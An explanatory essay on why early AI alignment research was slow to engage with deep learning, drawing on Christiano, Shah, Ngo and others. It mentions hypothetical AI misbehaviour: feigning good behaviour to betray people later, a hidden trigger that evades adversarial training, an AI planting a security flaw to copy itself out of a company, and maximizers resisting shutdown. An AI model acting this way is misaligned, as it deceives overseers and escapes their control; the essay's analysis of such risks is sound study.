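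Christiano didn't suggest that the approach had lacked money. As a donor, he had trouble finding alignment projects that still needed funding. In the previous year he had supported Ought, as well as a prize for alignment research and an open call that paid three or four people to work outside any organization. He discussed skills mainly in connection with hiring. OpenAI wanted engineers who were willing to spend some months learning machine learning, and he thought that philosophers and computer scientists without that background could study parts of amplification and debate. He didn't claim that a lack of machine learning skills had kept earlier alignment researchers away from deep learning.

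### What he and MIRI disagreed about

Christiano thought he was radically closer to MIRI on most questions than almost anyone else in machine learning was. The table lists the main differences he described, with the year of the interview. The MIRI column gives his account of MIRI's position.

| Question | Christiano | MIRI, according to Christiano | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can researchers align prosaic AGI? | More likely than not | Very unlikely, so look for other ways to build AI | 2018 |
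| Would a very different way of building AI be as efficient? | The further from the default path, the harder | Quite possibly as efficient or more so | 2018 |
| Could researchers solve alignment on paper in advance? | At least a one-in-three chance | Close to no chance | 2019 |
| Who should make sure that AI systems build safe successors? | Mostly the AI systems, if people align the first ones | Today's researchers | 2019 |
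| Must an aligned system be as useful as unaligned rivals? | Yes, this is a central requirement | Less important, and a system that does one thing may be enough | 2019 |
| How long from AI that doubles human productivity to AI that makes human labor obsolete? | Probably one to five years | A good chance of about a month (Yudkowsky's view) | 2021 |

Several of these differences multiply, so people who agreed on a good deal could reach very different levels of alarm. In August 2019 Christiano told AI Impacts that the odds were perhaps two to one that a non-trivial alignment problem existed. He gave researchers at least a one-in-three chance of solving it on paper. If that failed, developers might still manage by trial and error. If that failed too, he told Wiblin the same month, there was still more than a one-in-three chance that people would recognize the danger and hold back enough for things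 to go well.

He gave no figure for trial and error. If it has an even chance of working, the chance that everything goes wrong is 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/2 × 2/3, or about 15%. That is close to his own guess that alignment failures would make the future about 10% worse. A pessimist who shared his estimate of human restraint, but was sure that the problem is real and gave no chance to a paper solution or to trial and error, would put the chance at 67%.

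Christiano described his numbers as made up, and he didn't think the chances were independent. A society incompetent enough to leave the problem unsolved is also less likely to hold back, so the outlook is worse than multiplying the chances would imply. But a partial solution on paper, some luck with trial and error and a little caution might be enough together, even if none would be alone.

### How much a failed attempt proves

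Christiano and MIRI also interpreted the lack of progress differently. MIRI's researchers believed they already knew the problem was hard. Christiano thought a few failed attempts were weak evidence of that, because in his experience researchers often fail at first and then find a solution within ten years. He said MIRI had several times presented something as a hard obstacle that, after more thought, turned out to have possible ways around it.

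Christiano and MIRI therefore drew different conclusions from the fact that most people weren't worried. If the evidence is already conclusive and people still aren't persuaded, they probably never will be. But Christiano wasn't yet convinced himself, so it didn't surprise him that others weren't. Bergal (2019) lists this among Christiano's key disagreements with MIRI. He thought there wasn't good evidence for confident pessimism, so people who were unconcerned in 2019 might still become concerned as AI approached human level.

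He expected much of that evidence to come from more capable systems. For instance, researchers might catch an AI that, despite modest efforts to prevent it, behaved well only to win enough trust to betray people later. They would also learn how models behave in unfamiliar situations, and whether a model picks up knowledge its supervisors lack and uses it to produce bad results that look good.

Whether such evidence applies to much more powerful AI depends on how quickly systems change. Christiano explained his view with an analogy to breeding. He thought he might well be able to breed an animal that was slightly smarter than a human and also docile and friendly, and that it could then help him breed the next one. As he understood MIRI's reply, the animal wouldn't stay friendly after a radical change in its intelligence or circumstances. He didn't see why it would need to, because each generation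 only had to produce a slightly smarter successor. MIRI's researchers seemed to expect the good behavior to break down a little more at each step. He admitted that the two sides had made little progress on this point and that he didn't understand why their intuitions differed.

In his 2021 conversation with Filan, Christiano said that learning from mistakes is sufficient if the measure used in training captures what people care about well enough and no single decision can do much damage. Developers can then keep retraining the system while it is in use. It will sometimes behave badly in new situations, but each mistake becomes part of its training. Christiano presented this as an easier problem to start with. It leaves out the decisions that worry a pessimist most, those that could cause a catastrophe before anyone can retrain the system.

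Adversarial training is meant to find such dangerous cases in advance. A person or another AI searches for situations in which the system misbehaves and trains it on them. Christiano accepted the formal objection that a system might respond to a signal that it can easily check but a tester can't easily produce. A hypothetical system might misbehave only when someone shows it the two prime factors of a certain enormous number. It can check the factors by multiplying them, but a tester may never find them. He hoped that researchers could get around this by examining the system's internal workings, or by asking a tester only to show how bad behavior was conceivable, without producing the input that would cause it. MIRI's researchers replied that such methods missed the essence of the problem. Christiano asked how they had identified an essence when hardly any candidate solutions had been tried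 and failed.

Christiano did agree with them that prosaic AI was bad for alignment. He told AI Impacts it was "about as bad as things would have gotten" because it relies so heavily on trial and error. He worked on it because he thought it might well happen.

### Unclear arguments and unready systems

In 2019 Christiano said that MIRI hadn't properly engaged with his case for iterated amplification, and that this was partly his fault for not explaining it clearly enough. He thought its researchers hadn't addressed even the clearest version available two years earlier, but he also said they weren't obliged to.

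MIRI's position was also hard to follow. Christiano said that it rested on a complicated cluster of intuitions that very few people in machine learning shared or even understood. Effective altruists who had tried to understand the dispute mostly came to understand one side but couldn't connect it to the other. There had also been a long quarrel over the word "alignment". Christiano used it for an AI that tries to do what people want, while MIRI used it for one that produces good outcomes, so he had started to say "intent alignment" to avoid confusion. All this would have made it difficult for a newcomer to choose between the two research programs on their merits, but Christiano was describing the debate and did not say how many people it had kept away.

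Christiano thought MIRI had become much less pessimistic over the previous four years about designing an objective that captures what people want. He also told Wiblin that OpenAI researchers who had started from amplification and from debate were now running similar experiments, and that the gap between them and long-term safety researchers at DeepMind had narrowed. But the field was still far from having a method that everyone expected to produce progress.

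The AI systems weren't ready either. In 2018 Christiano said that holding an interesting debate seemed to be at the limit of what existing AI could learn. Researchers could study simpler cases while waiting for AI to improve, or push existing systems as far as they would go. Over the next year his team put much of its effort into infrastructure and scaling up language models, so that the behavior they wanted to study would begin to appear. This was a small concession to the people he had argued against in 2016, who thought the field should wait. He still believed that researchers could usefully work on the ideas beforehand, but some of the experiments depended on AI that nobody had built yet. He mentioned this as an obstacle to his own work and didn't use it to explain why others had stayed away.

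In 2018, Wiblin asked Christiano how the dispute would look to someone fifty years in the future. Christiano gave a 50–60% chance that his own view would prove clearly correct and a 10–20% chance that MIRI's would. If MIRI's did, he said, his "presence in this debate just made things worse". In the remaining cases, he thought both sides might have been badly wrong or both might have had something important to say. He was glad that MIRI was pursuing its research, although he thought work aimed directly at the questions that mattered to him would answer them several times more efficiently.

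### What had changed by 2021

By December 2021 Christiano had become more worried about how people would respond to a crisis. He told Filan that the response to COVID-19 had been at about the 25th percentile of what he would have expected, even though the pandemic disrupted huge numbers of lives and got a great deal of attention from clever people. He concluded that people may fail to take obvious steps that everybody assumed they would take. In the calculation above, lowering the chance of restraint from one in three to one in six raises the risk from about 15% to about 19%. Overall, he now estimated that misaligned AI would reduce the future's expected value by 10–20%. In 2019 he had said 10%, but he had made that number up and warned that he would give a different one if asked again, so the difference is only weak evidence that his view had changed.

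Five years after arguing that researchers should prepare for deep learning to transform the world, Christiano still thought this could take decades. He gave a 5–10% chance that within ten years AI would let people get things done about twice as fast, a 25% chance within twenty years and a 50% chance within forty.

He saw a larger change in the people around him. When Filan asked how his views compared with those in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Christiano said he had discussed the book with Bostrom while Bostrom was writing it, and had doubted even then that a single developer would gain enough of an advantage to dictate to everyone else. Bostrom had considered dropping the chapter about futures with many powerful actors, while Christiano found it odd to give the great majority of possible outcomes only one chapter. Since then, he said, the AI safety community had moved toward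 expecting very large projects and a more gradual buildup.

Christiano gave two reasons why views had shifted toward expecting AI to develop gradually. As more people joined the discussion, its views became more like the ones ordinary people hold on ordinary questions. He also liked to think that the earlier picture had rested on assumptions nobody had examined closely. He didn't mention prosaic alignment, but the two topics are connected because, if powerful AI emerges gradually from large projects, the systems those projects are already building are a better guide to it. He acknowledged that Yudkowsky would attribute the shift to people's preference for comfortable stories, since steady progress is more comfortable than sudden upheaval. Christiano called that explanation plausible but didn't accept it.

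## What does Rohin Shah say led early researchers away from deep learning?

Neither AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019) nor Shah's December 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours gives a cause for the field's slow turn toward deep learning. Shah has criticized the arguments that early alignment researchers relied on, but he doesn't say that those arguments kept the field away from deep learning. His most direct evidence is about his own choices. In 2019 he thought there was a fair chance that existing methods would produce AGI, but much of his research had another aim because for some time he "couldn't see research that felt useful" for solving alignment.

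Wiblin dates Shah's start in AI safety to 2017, the year after Christiano's post, so the delay had already begun when Shah joined the field. In his doctoral thesis at Berkeley, Shah argued that people have arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so an AI system should be able to infer some of their preferences just by looking at those surroundings. For example, an intact vase in a busy room suggests that people have taken care not to knock it over. By 2023 he was leading one of DeepMind's two safety teams, and by late 2025 he was head of AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind.

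In December 2025, Shah recalled that he had first worried that people would struggle to supervise AI systems whose arguments they couldn't follow, and that very capable systems might reason in ways so alien that people would have to rely on other AI systems to check them. Both worries apply to neural networks at least as well as to idealized agents. If his memory is accurate, deep learning didn't contradict the picture of AI he started from.

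His 2019 interview is a better guide to what he believed at the time. He guessed that AGI had about a 50% chance of arriving within two decades, and a 30–40% chance of arriving in that time through roughly current techniques. The second figure is at least three times the minimum Christiano's argument needed. Shah expected researchers to train a system on a very wide range of tasks, probably with reinforcement learning, until it picked up the concepts people use. When the interviewer pointed out that this assumed enough computing power would be available, Shah answered that he had no good reason to believe it would be and that perhaps he should lower his figures. He also mentioned the Median Group, forecasters who accepted some of his analysis but thought AGI was extremely far away because evolution had used far more computation than people could match.

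### What coherence theorems prove

Shah's best-known criticism of the early case for AI risk is a 2018 post, *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*. Coherence arguments start from rules about preferences that seem hard to reject, such as the rule that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. Suppose a program breaks this rule by preferring apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and pays a cent for each swap to a fruit it prefers. After three swaps it has the fruit it started with and three cents less. In Shah's summary, an agent that breaks these rules follows a dominated strategy, meaning that another strategy never does worse and does better in at least one situation.

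The best-known theorem, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, concerns an agent's preferences between gambles. If these preferences obey four such rules, there is a utility function *u* that gives each outcome a number, and the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. The expected utility of a gamble with outcomes x₁ to xₙ and probabilities p₁ to pₙ is p₁u(x₁) + … + pₙu(xₙ). The theorem guarantees that some utility function fits the agent's choices, but it doesn't specify what the function rewards.

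The argument for danger added that an AI much smarter than people wouldn't make mistakes they could notice and exploit, so to them it would look like a utility maximizer. It also held that a maximizer of almost any goal would have reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off, because both would help it achieve that goal. In 2019, Shah attributed this position to Yudkowsky, and perhaps to MIRI as a whole.

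Shah replied that any behavior maximizes some utility function. For example, a robot that only twitches gets the highest possible score under a utility function that assigns 1 to the complete history of its movements and 0 to every other possible history, so nobody can show that it is inconsistent. AI Impacts credits Shah with this point and states it more generally, saying that an agent could have a utility function that rates whatever it actually did above every alternative. The same argument applies to the fruit trader. If it cares about whole histories and likes going around in circles, paying three cents to do so is consistent with its preferences.

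The robot has no use for money, allies or a way to stop people from switching it off. These help an agent with goals about the state of the world, such as a company's profits or the number of paperclips in existence. Coherence alone doesn't show that an advanced AI will have such goals.

In a discussion under the post, Shah accepted that utility maximization does rule some things out once one specifies everything a system would do, including in situations it never encounters. He thought his conclusion still held, because coherence arguments don't imply AI risk without further assumptions about the world or about which utility functions are likely.

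Under Shah's argument, danger from advanced AI is possible but not guaranteed. Anyone who expects such an AI to seek power needs another reason to think it will pursue goals, such as that people might build it to do so or that training might have that effect. Shah took the second possibility seriously. In 2019 he put the chance at about 70% that an AGI built soon with then-current techniques would be a "mesa optimizer", a trained system that itself searches for good actions.

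Shah explained this with tic-tac-toe. A search for a program that plays well might first find a list of rules of thumb, such as taking the center square and blocking an opponent who has two in a row. Eventually it might find a program that does its own searching, playing out every possible continuation and choosing a move that can't lose. Shah thought that for many tasks gradient descent would do best by finding a program that searches, because gradient descent is slow and simple. He expected the result to resemble a person, with a mixture of drives that nobody could separate neatly into a goal and an intelligence. He said this mostly "reduces my confidence in existing arguments" and did not give him an argument that AI was safe.

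### The case for a pressure toward goals

In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez summarized Shah's argument that maximizing a utility function doesn't make behavior goal-directed, because any behavior maximizes some utility function and not all behavior is goal-directed. Fernandez called the argument technically sound but thought it missed an important connection between utility maximization and goal-directedness.

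Katja Grace of AI Impacts made the main reply in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), arguing that coherence arguments may discourage behavior that they permit. For example, an office-supplies program might prefer each of three suppliers to the next in a circle and pay a fee each time it switches. Once it notices the losses, it could start to value switching itself, which the theorem permits. But if it already has even a vague preference for keeping the office supplied cheaply, it is more likely to settle on a consistent ranking and pursue that preference more effectively than before.

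This reply replaces a claim about every advanced AI with a claim about what tends to happen to systems that already have some goals, lose something by being inconsistent, and can change themselves or have developers who will change them. It doesn't restore the original proof. The pressure could be strong for a system that trades all day and negligible for one that answers isolated questions. Shah and Grace then debated the point in the comments. The title of Shah's post on the Alignment Forum now uses "entail" instead of "imply", which suits his argument better because a theorem can fail to guarantee something and still make it more likely.

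### Whether the error explains the neglect

Shah presents the coherence argument as a mistake about risk. In the comments on his post, he told a critic that he wouldn't have written it if everyone found the point as obvious as the critic did, so he evidently thought many readers were making that mistake. This is some evidence that the idea was widespread, but it doesn't show whether it influenced anyone's choice of research.

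One could construct a causal explanation from the coherence argument, though Shah doesn't. If every sufficiently advanced AI must behave like a utility maximizer, researchers can study maximizers in the abstract and leave the details of neural networks for later. What is known about MIRI supports this explanation only partly. In 2018 Soares argued that systems built on the principles of current ones would be too opaque to align, a concern that doesn't depend on coherence.

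In 2019, Shah described an underlying disagreement with MIRI. As he understood it, MIRI's researchers believed that there is one correct way to learn or reason, which people could in principle discover and write down as a program. Shah's view was closer to that of the economist Robin Hanson, who saw intelligence as a messy collection of methods for particular tasks. It made sense to look for a theory of intelligence first if MIRI was right, but if Hanson was right, such a theory might not exist and researchers would learn more from studying particular systems. Shah had never resolved this disagreement with anyone and didn't expect conversation to help. He also thought that proving an AI system beneficial was basically impossible, though he wasn't sure MIRI was trying to do this.

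This is the closest Shah comes to blaming a doctrine, and he describes it as a disagreement that neither side knew how to settle. He gave a similar account in his newsletter issue *Why AI risk might be solved*, where he suggested that MIRI might be more pessimistic than Christiano partly because it took a somewhat broader view of what AI safety includes.

Shah also explained why machine learning researchers were slow to take an interest in alignment. In the interview *Rohin Shah on DeepMind* (Wiblin and Harris 2023), he called the field "fairly allergic to conceptual arguments". Theorists had often tried to explain how neural networks work, but their theories predicted experiments poorly, so researchers wanted to see results. Shah partly agreed. Much of the conceptual work on the Alignment Forum did little to change his mind, because he assumed there were counterarguments he hadn't thought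 of.

Shah thought a few conceptual arguments were strong enough to deserve more attention, including one about training. In reinforcement learning, the reward affects a network only through the adjustments it causes during training. Suppose a delivery robot is rewarded for reaching the customer's door, and every door in training is red. A reward for reaching red objects would have produced the same adjustments, and so the same robot. Its designers can't tell from its training whether it will go to a blue door or a red mailbox when it meets both. Choosing the correct reward therefore isn't enough, although Shah said most machine learning researchers thought it was. This argument for risk is based on how deep learning works and doesn't assume that the AI is a perfect maximizer.

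Advances in AI seem to have persuaded more people than arguments did. Shah said in 2025 that DeepMind used to survey its researchers about the risks of AI and ask what had changed their minds about safety. He recalled that all but one named some improvement in what AI could do, such as GPT-4. These researchers already worked on deep learning, so their answers help explain why they came late to alignment much more than why alignment researchers came late to deep learning.

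Shah says little about institutions in the early years. DeepMind had a team working on AGI safety well before he joined, which he took as a sign that the company cared, since nobody had forced it to spend the money. In 2025 he complained that universities reward complicated, formal-looking methods over simple ones, but he was explaining why companies ignore some current research. In 2019 he said he would probably move to work more relevant to alignment, but possibly not until he graduated, because he had a thesis to finish. He doesn't claim that alignment researchers lacked deep learning skills. His recent remarks on skills are about DeepMind's need for people who can build safety measures into its products.

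### His estimates in 2019 and 2025

In August 2019, Shah estimated a 90% chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by acting against people, even without additional effort from longtermists, people who give great weight to the far future. AI Impacts called the figure extremely rough, and Shah first gave it as 80–90%. The estimate assumed that the AI safety field vanished but that its existing work and the conscientious researchers elsewhere in AI remained. It was his view before he took other researchers' opinions into account.

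His most important reason was that he expected AI to improve gradually, so systems would fail in small ways before they could fail catastrophically, and researchers would correct the causes. If AI instead went from below human level to far above it within a week, he put the chance of doom at 70% or more, though he trusted that number even less. The two estimates are consistent only if he thought the chance of such a jump was at most about one in seven, because 0.7 × 1/7 is already 10%.

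One forum commenter on Shah's figure said that, judging from private conversations in the Bay Area, he seemed unusually optimistic for a safety researcher. Another doubted this, arguing that a 10% chance of catastrophe is easily enough to make someone join the field. Shah's optimism therefore didn't conflict with his choice of career, and it gave him no reason to avoid deep learning.

In December 2025 he still thought that catastrophe was unlikely, but he gave no percentage, and he was answering a different question.

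| | August 2019 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome he discussed | Extinction through AI acting against people | Catastrophic misalignment |
| Safety work he assumed | Existing work, with no extra effort by longtermists | Continuing work at AI companies |
| Estimate | About 90% that it won't happen | Probably won't happen |
| How people could understand an AI's reasoning | It would learn concepts like theirs | It writes out its reasoning in ordinary language, for perhaps four or five more years |
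| How AI developers behave | Likely to be careful, since extinction would hurt them too | Well motivated, but able to do only a few things for safety at a time |

Shah's conclusions were similar, but his reasons had partly changed. He still expected gradual progress and early warnings, but he now relied on monitoring what models write and restricting what they can do inside a company. He also wanted outside auditors to examine the companies' work. He said the arguments for catastrophe made it plausible but didn't show that it was likely. By 2025 he was using "prosaic alignment research" to mean ordinary machine learning research on faults that researchers can see now or expect in the next few models, which Ngo regards as a misreading of the term.

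Shah didn't think the good behavior of current systems proved him right. The problems that first worried him arise when AI systems outthink their supervisors, and he said the systems of 2025 weren't capable enough to test the solutions. He said he would take the danger much more seriously if an audit caught a model planting a security flaw so that it could copy itself out of the company, though he wasn't sure he expected this ever to happen.

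## Do other early researchers blame hiring, funding and employers?

Several other early researchers describe trouble with hiring, funding or employers, but none of those discussed here gives it as the main reason alignment research turned slowly toward deep learning. Richard Ngo gives the fullest account of hiring. He describes DeepMind, which already worked on deep learning, having trouble finding machine learning researchers who took AGI seriously.

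### Recruiting at DeepMind

When Ngo joined DeepMind in 2018, its co-founder Shane Legg had recently set up two teams concerned with AGI. One worked on safety, and the other, which some staff nicknamed the "danger team", trained AI systems to control characters in simulated worlds. In *What just happened?*, Ngo recalls that the safety team mainly hired people without traditional machine learning backgrounds, while the other team was mostly research engineers because too few research scientists wanted to focus on AGI. He thinks both teams had trouble recruiting because they took AGI much more seriously than the rest of the company.

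According to *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (Filan, 2022), Ngo was a research engineer at DeepMind. He worked on the safety team, so he could see his colleagues' backgrounds for himself, but his explanation is an inference about people who chose not to join. He gives no numbers, and he doesn't say that the recruits' training led the team away from deep learning. In 2019, he and his colleagues Jan Leike and Miljan Martic worked on training virtual characters to follow written instructions, partly with human feedback.

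Leike's background in the theory of idealized agents didn't make him doubt deep learning. Ngo remembers a 2019 talk in which Leike told the safety team that AGI might be about six years away, because he expected existing methods to keep improving as they scaled up. As far as Ngo could tell, almost nobody else at DeepMind except Legg was sympathetic to this view. Ngo thinks Leike was right to expect faster progress than his colleagues did, but wrong about the date. Ngo's account doesn't include any explanation from Leike of why others disagreed.

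Ngo's own explanation is that DeepMind's most senior people were scientists with strong views about which algorithms would move AI forward. The few who thought seriously about AGI tended to believe that it would require a body, real or simulated. DeepMind therefore paid little attention to OpenAI's early language models, and its only language research in 2018 and 2019 took place in game-like worlds. That changed after Geoffrey Irving arrived from OpenAI and began work on DeepMind's first large language model in 2020. Until then, nobody at DeepMind was building a general-purpose language model, so its safety researchers had none in-house to experiment on.

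A later recruitment post, *DeepMind is hiring for the Scalable Alignment and Alignment Teams*, describes how the two teams worked. The Scalable Alignment Team worked mainly with large language models. The Alignment Team first used conceptual arguments to judge whether a technique could plausibly work for much more capable systems, which let it try ideas faster but gave it less useful feedback from reality. A DeepMind researcher estimated that the two teams had about 20 to 25 full-time people.

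OpenAI was also short of alignment researchers. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* estimates that about 7 of its roughly 400 employees worked on its scalable alignment team. The post attributes this to a lack of strong candidates and says OpenAI would have loved to hire more. It also accepts an estimate of 300 full-time technical safety researchers worldwide, compared with at least 100,000 people working on machine learning. These figures date from after the period of neglect, and they show a shortage of all kinds of alignment researchers.

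Universities may have contributed to the shortage. A researcher who later joined DeepMind's Scalable Alignment Team recalls feeling alone when they first worried about AGI. Nobody else in their university program worked on the problem, and their first adviser thought the idea was dumb. This is one person's experience, but a student in that position would have had little chance to learn machine learning and alignment together.

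### MIRI's skills and isolation

The clearest early comment on the skills of MIRI's researchers comes from a donor who explained, around the end of 2016, why they were giving to MIRI that year. The donor had talked with the researchers over about three years and read some of their work. The donor doubted that MIRI might be occupying people who would otherwise do something more important, because its researchers often had a different background from the one needed for agendas closer to machine learning.

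This was an outsider's impression, and the donor claimed only that it was "often" true. MIRI had assigned five people to its machine learning agenda that summer. The donor was writing before the agenda ended and so wasn't explaining its failure. But if the donor was right, MIRI couldn't easily have moved the rest of its staff to deep learning, even if its leaders had wanted to.

A MIRI board member who joined the discussion under the donor's post wanted researchers from a variety of fields, including physics, mathematics and AI, along with bright recent graduates. The board member thought that a young field without agreed methods develops faster if researchers have secure funding, follow their own interests and face no pressure to choose a particular approach. Under such a policy, the amount of work on deep learning depends on what researchers enjoy. An early contributor to agent foundations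 later called that work an "extremely fun field of math/philosophy" and doubted that it had much to do with aligning the systems now under development.

MIRI also had trouble explaining its work. For more than a year, the donor couldn't see why decision theory mattered to AI safety, and only later came to see how it might. Someone who had attended a MIRI workshop promised to write up one of the ideas discussed there, and could explain it fairly easily at a party but got completely lost trying to write it down. This person concluded that much of what MIRI knew existed only as folklore. A machine learning researcher who wanted to criticize or use these ideas would have needed to meet the people who held them.

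The harshest criticism of MIRI's insularity comes from a theorist whom MIRI used to pay and who still runs a mathematical research program. The theorist says MIRI became something of an echo chamber, gave too little attention to earlier research out of hubris, and was poorly organized. MIRI never asked for silence, but the theorist mostly kept quiet about this while on its payroll and still finds it unnerving to criticize the people who pay one's salary.

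However, the theorist blames MIRI for damaging theoretical work through its insularity, not for delaying work on deep learning. The theorist thinks that MIRI could have achieved much more in agent foundations, and that when it all but declared defeat, many people concluded that every approach of that kind was hopeless. If so, MIRI's pessimism may have helped drive people elsewhere.

A former research associate gives a smaller example in the comments on *What just happened?*. The associate joined when MIRI was still the Singularity Institute, hoping to do mathematics on decision theory, but found less of it than expected. Several emails a day about saving the world became overwhelming on top of a job at Google, and the associate left the program later that year. MIRI's way of working could evidently put off people who already liked its subject.

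### Hendrycks's case for learning from machine learning

Dan Hendrycks, a machine learning researcher, made a more general criticism in a 2022 series on "pragmatic AI safety." He and his co-author thought that people trying to make AI safe needed to know how the machine learning field works. They called deep learning mostly an engineering science, in which people try many things and often can't explain why one of them worked. Theory had so far given deep learning little practical guidance, so they didn't expect researchers to make much progress through theory alone.

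Their main example is computer vision. In the 1980s, many researchers treated it as applied mathematics and worked on geometry and optimization. Very able people spent years on this without solving the problem, and deep learning became the dominant method in the 2010s. The authors remark that a person who wants a robot to deliver mail shouldn't start with differential geometry, and that researchers with a problem to solve "don't get to choose their favorite paradigm".

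They also describe "tsunamis", new methods that make most earlier techniques irrelevant. Somebody who cared about AI safety in the late 2000s could hardly have invented an algorithm that was still useful in 2022, but a good dataset might have stayed useful, and so would the researchers themselves. The authors argue that if more researchers had worked on safety in 2009, there would have been many more professors in the subject by 2022, and those professors would have recruited students.

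This is the closest Hendrycks comes to explaining the history through personnel. It implies that an early shortage of researchers gets worse with time, because each missing researcher would also have trained students. Christiano had defended early work for the lessons and practice it would provide, whereas Hendrycks expected the community to outlast most of its methods.

Computer vision shows that mathematical theory did badly at making systems capable, but one critic replied that this doesn't settle whether theory can make them safe. The critic said theorists had predicted failures that later appeared in real systems, including attacks on image classifiers. Safety might also require giving up some performance, which a field devoted to performance would have no reason to do. Plenty of people were already improving systems by trial and error, so the critic wanted some of their experience to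 go into theory. Hendrycks's argument is therefore stronger as advice to learn how machine learning works than as proof that the theorists had wasted their time.

Ngo has the opposite complaint about the field's later years. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power?* quotes his view that alignment researchers gave up some clarity about AGI to conform to how machine learning researchers think. Both criticisms could be right, since the field may have started too far from machine learning and later moved too close to it.

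### What funders backed

For two or three years, the 2016 donor had wanted AI safety to engage more with mainstream AI research, and had thought MIRI badly suited to this. By the end of 2016 such work was growing quickly and the donor thought it was short of people, while MIRI had just missed a fundraising target. The donor also wanted more people to work on Christiano's agenda but didn't know how to fund it directly. So despite liking prosaic alignment, the donor gave money to MIRI, partly because MIRI could use it. Christiano also had trouble finding alignment projects that needed his donations.

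Open Philanthropy's support for theory was also qualified. After its 2016 review, it compared the MIRI work it had examined with what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The donor thought this unfair. A former MIRI executive, who worked at Open Philanthropy but had no part in the grant, also gave to MIRI privately that year and had a similar reaction. Open Philanthropy then made the larger grant of 2017, so its judgment of MIRI improved considerably in about a year.

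More recent critics blame Open Philanthropy for helping deep learning too much. One commenter on *What just happened?* repeats the view that Open Philanthropy's funding of OpenAI made the world less safe. Wei Dai, a longtime participant in these debates, replied to Ngo that more money for MIRI in 2016 would have paid for a small team's attempt to build a self-improving AI. When asked for evidence, Dai cited a plan from around 2013 and said he couldn't remember any clear retraction of it until much later. He also said that Jessica Taylor, who worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, told him some time after 2016 that MIRI was recruiting for a serious push toward AGI.

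Dai was partly reporting what somebody else had told him, and Ngo suspected him of overstating the plan. Ngo also thought that MIRI's strategy would at least have failed gracefully, because it began with solving agent foundations and didn't involve spending large sums on systems that nobody understood. Neither says that a lack of money kept researchers from studying deep learning. Ngo dates the field's move toward practical experiments to about the time when OpenAI was founded and Open Philanthropy became active. This timing doesn't prove that either event caused the change, but it makes it harder to blame funders for the delay.

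By the 2020s, some theorists were short of money. A member of the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague says the group worked on theory and avoided publishing ideas that might make AI more capable. It then had trouble keeping staff and getting funding, mostly between 2023 and 2025, though its funding had improved by 2026. Another alignment researcher guessed that a job making AI more capable would pay ten times as much.

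### Waiting for systems worth studying

Researchers who worked on neural networks from the beginning remember other obstacles. Anthropic, the AI company that Dario Amodei and several colleagues founded after leaving OpenAI, published a conversation among its co-founders called *Building Anthropic*. One of them, who joined OpenAI in 2016, remembered "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" as something like the first mainstream paper on AI safety. The founders say the paper was meant partly to connect safety with practical machine learning and partly to build a consensus that safety was a legitimate concern. They remember the skeptics as other AI researchers, who already knew how to train neural networks.

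Amodei's background was very different from that of a typical MIRI researcher. In the Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic*, he calls his group "fairly empirically minded" people who care a lot about AI safety, and his sister Daniela says they had worked together at places including Google Brain, OpenAI, universities and startups. But Ngo recalls that Amodei was new to alignment in 2016 and published little about his approach. Around 2018, Amodei wrote a long document arguing that more computing power would keep making AI more capable, but he never released it. He therefore had less chance to persuade alignment researchers outside his circle than Christiano, who wrote constantly.

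Irving points to the weakness of the systems themselves. In Sebastian Mallaby's book *The Infinity Machine*, which Ngo quotes, Irving recalls that his colleagues at OpenAI struggled for a while to get language models to follow instructions, then decided to "just make the language models stronger". Anthropic's first paper offers a similar excuse for the whole field. It describes most earlier alignment research as confined to very specialized systems, limited to part of the problem, or speculative, and says that highly capable general-purpose AI hadn't been available to study. People at companies building such systems had an interest in saying so, because it justified their work. The excuse is still plausible for many experiments, and Christiano had made the same point about debate in 2018.

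In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, suggested that researchers practice alignment on "narrowly superhuman" models, which have more knowledge of some subject than the people supervising them. For example, a language model might have absorbed a lot of medical knowledge but give poor advice because it was trained to continue text, not to help patients. Researchers would ask people without medical training to teach it to give good advice, and would use doctors only to check the result. If the doctors approved, the researchers would have some evidence that people can supervise a system with more knowledge than they have. This kind of test is called sandwiching because the model's ability lies between that of its supervisors and that of the experts. Few models in 2016 had enough knowledge of any broad subject for such a test to be useful.

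In a forum discussion the following year, a reader told Cotra that a wide gap separated the AI safety movement from the machine learning field, because the first relied mainly on theory and the second on experimental results. She replied that most of the technical work still needed was empirical. She was skeptical of most theoretical alignment research, except the Alignment Research Center's, and disclosed that its founder, Christiano, was her husband. She credited early thinkers such as Bostrom and Yudkowsky with drawing attention to the problem, but compared them to founding chief executives, who often own only about 10% of a company once it has grown large.

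Cotra thought there was much less good empirical work than there could have been. She thought one important reason was that the people doing it didn't always share her view of the problem, so they concentrated on difficulties she considered less central. She also said that everything is hard, especially when researchers have to use systems far weaker than the ones they worry about. Although she was judging the quality of the experiments rather than the number of researchers, her remark suggests that hiring more machine learning experts wouldn't have been enough if they had other problems in mind.

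### What employers discouraged

Ngo says the most about pressure from employers, and he counts himself among those who gave in to it. He writes in *What just happened?* that prestige, money and closeness to power were a large part of what drew him to OpenAI in 2021. He later found that he had downvoted a post criticizing the alignment community's failure to challenge AI companies, and he thinks he did so because he was afraid of alienating OpenAI. He also couldn't find any public criticism of OpenAI by Christiano from his time there, though he acknowledges that people don't normally criticize their employers in public.

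Ngo has direct knowledge of his own fear, but he is inferring the motives of others. He also describes pressure not to criticize companies that were building ever larger neural networks. That pressure would have made alignment researchers more willing to work on deep learning, which is one of his current criticisms of the field. Irving had mixed feelings about the work itself. He later explained that he had hoped the safety benefits of technical work at AI companies would outweigh the risk of speeding up AI, but found the arguments "uneasy to live in day to day". He left for the British government's AI Security Institute.

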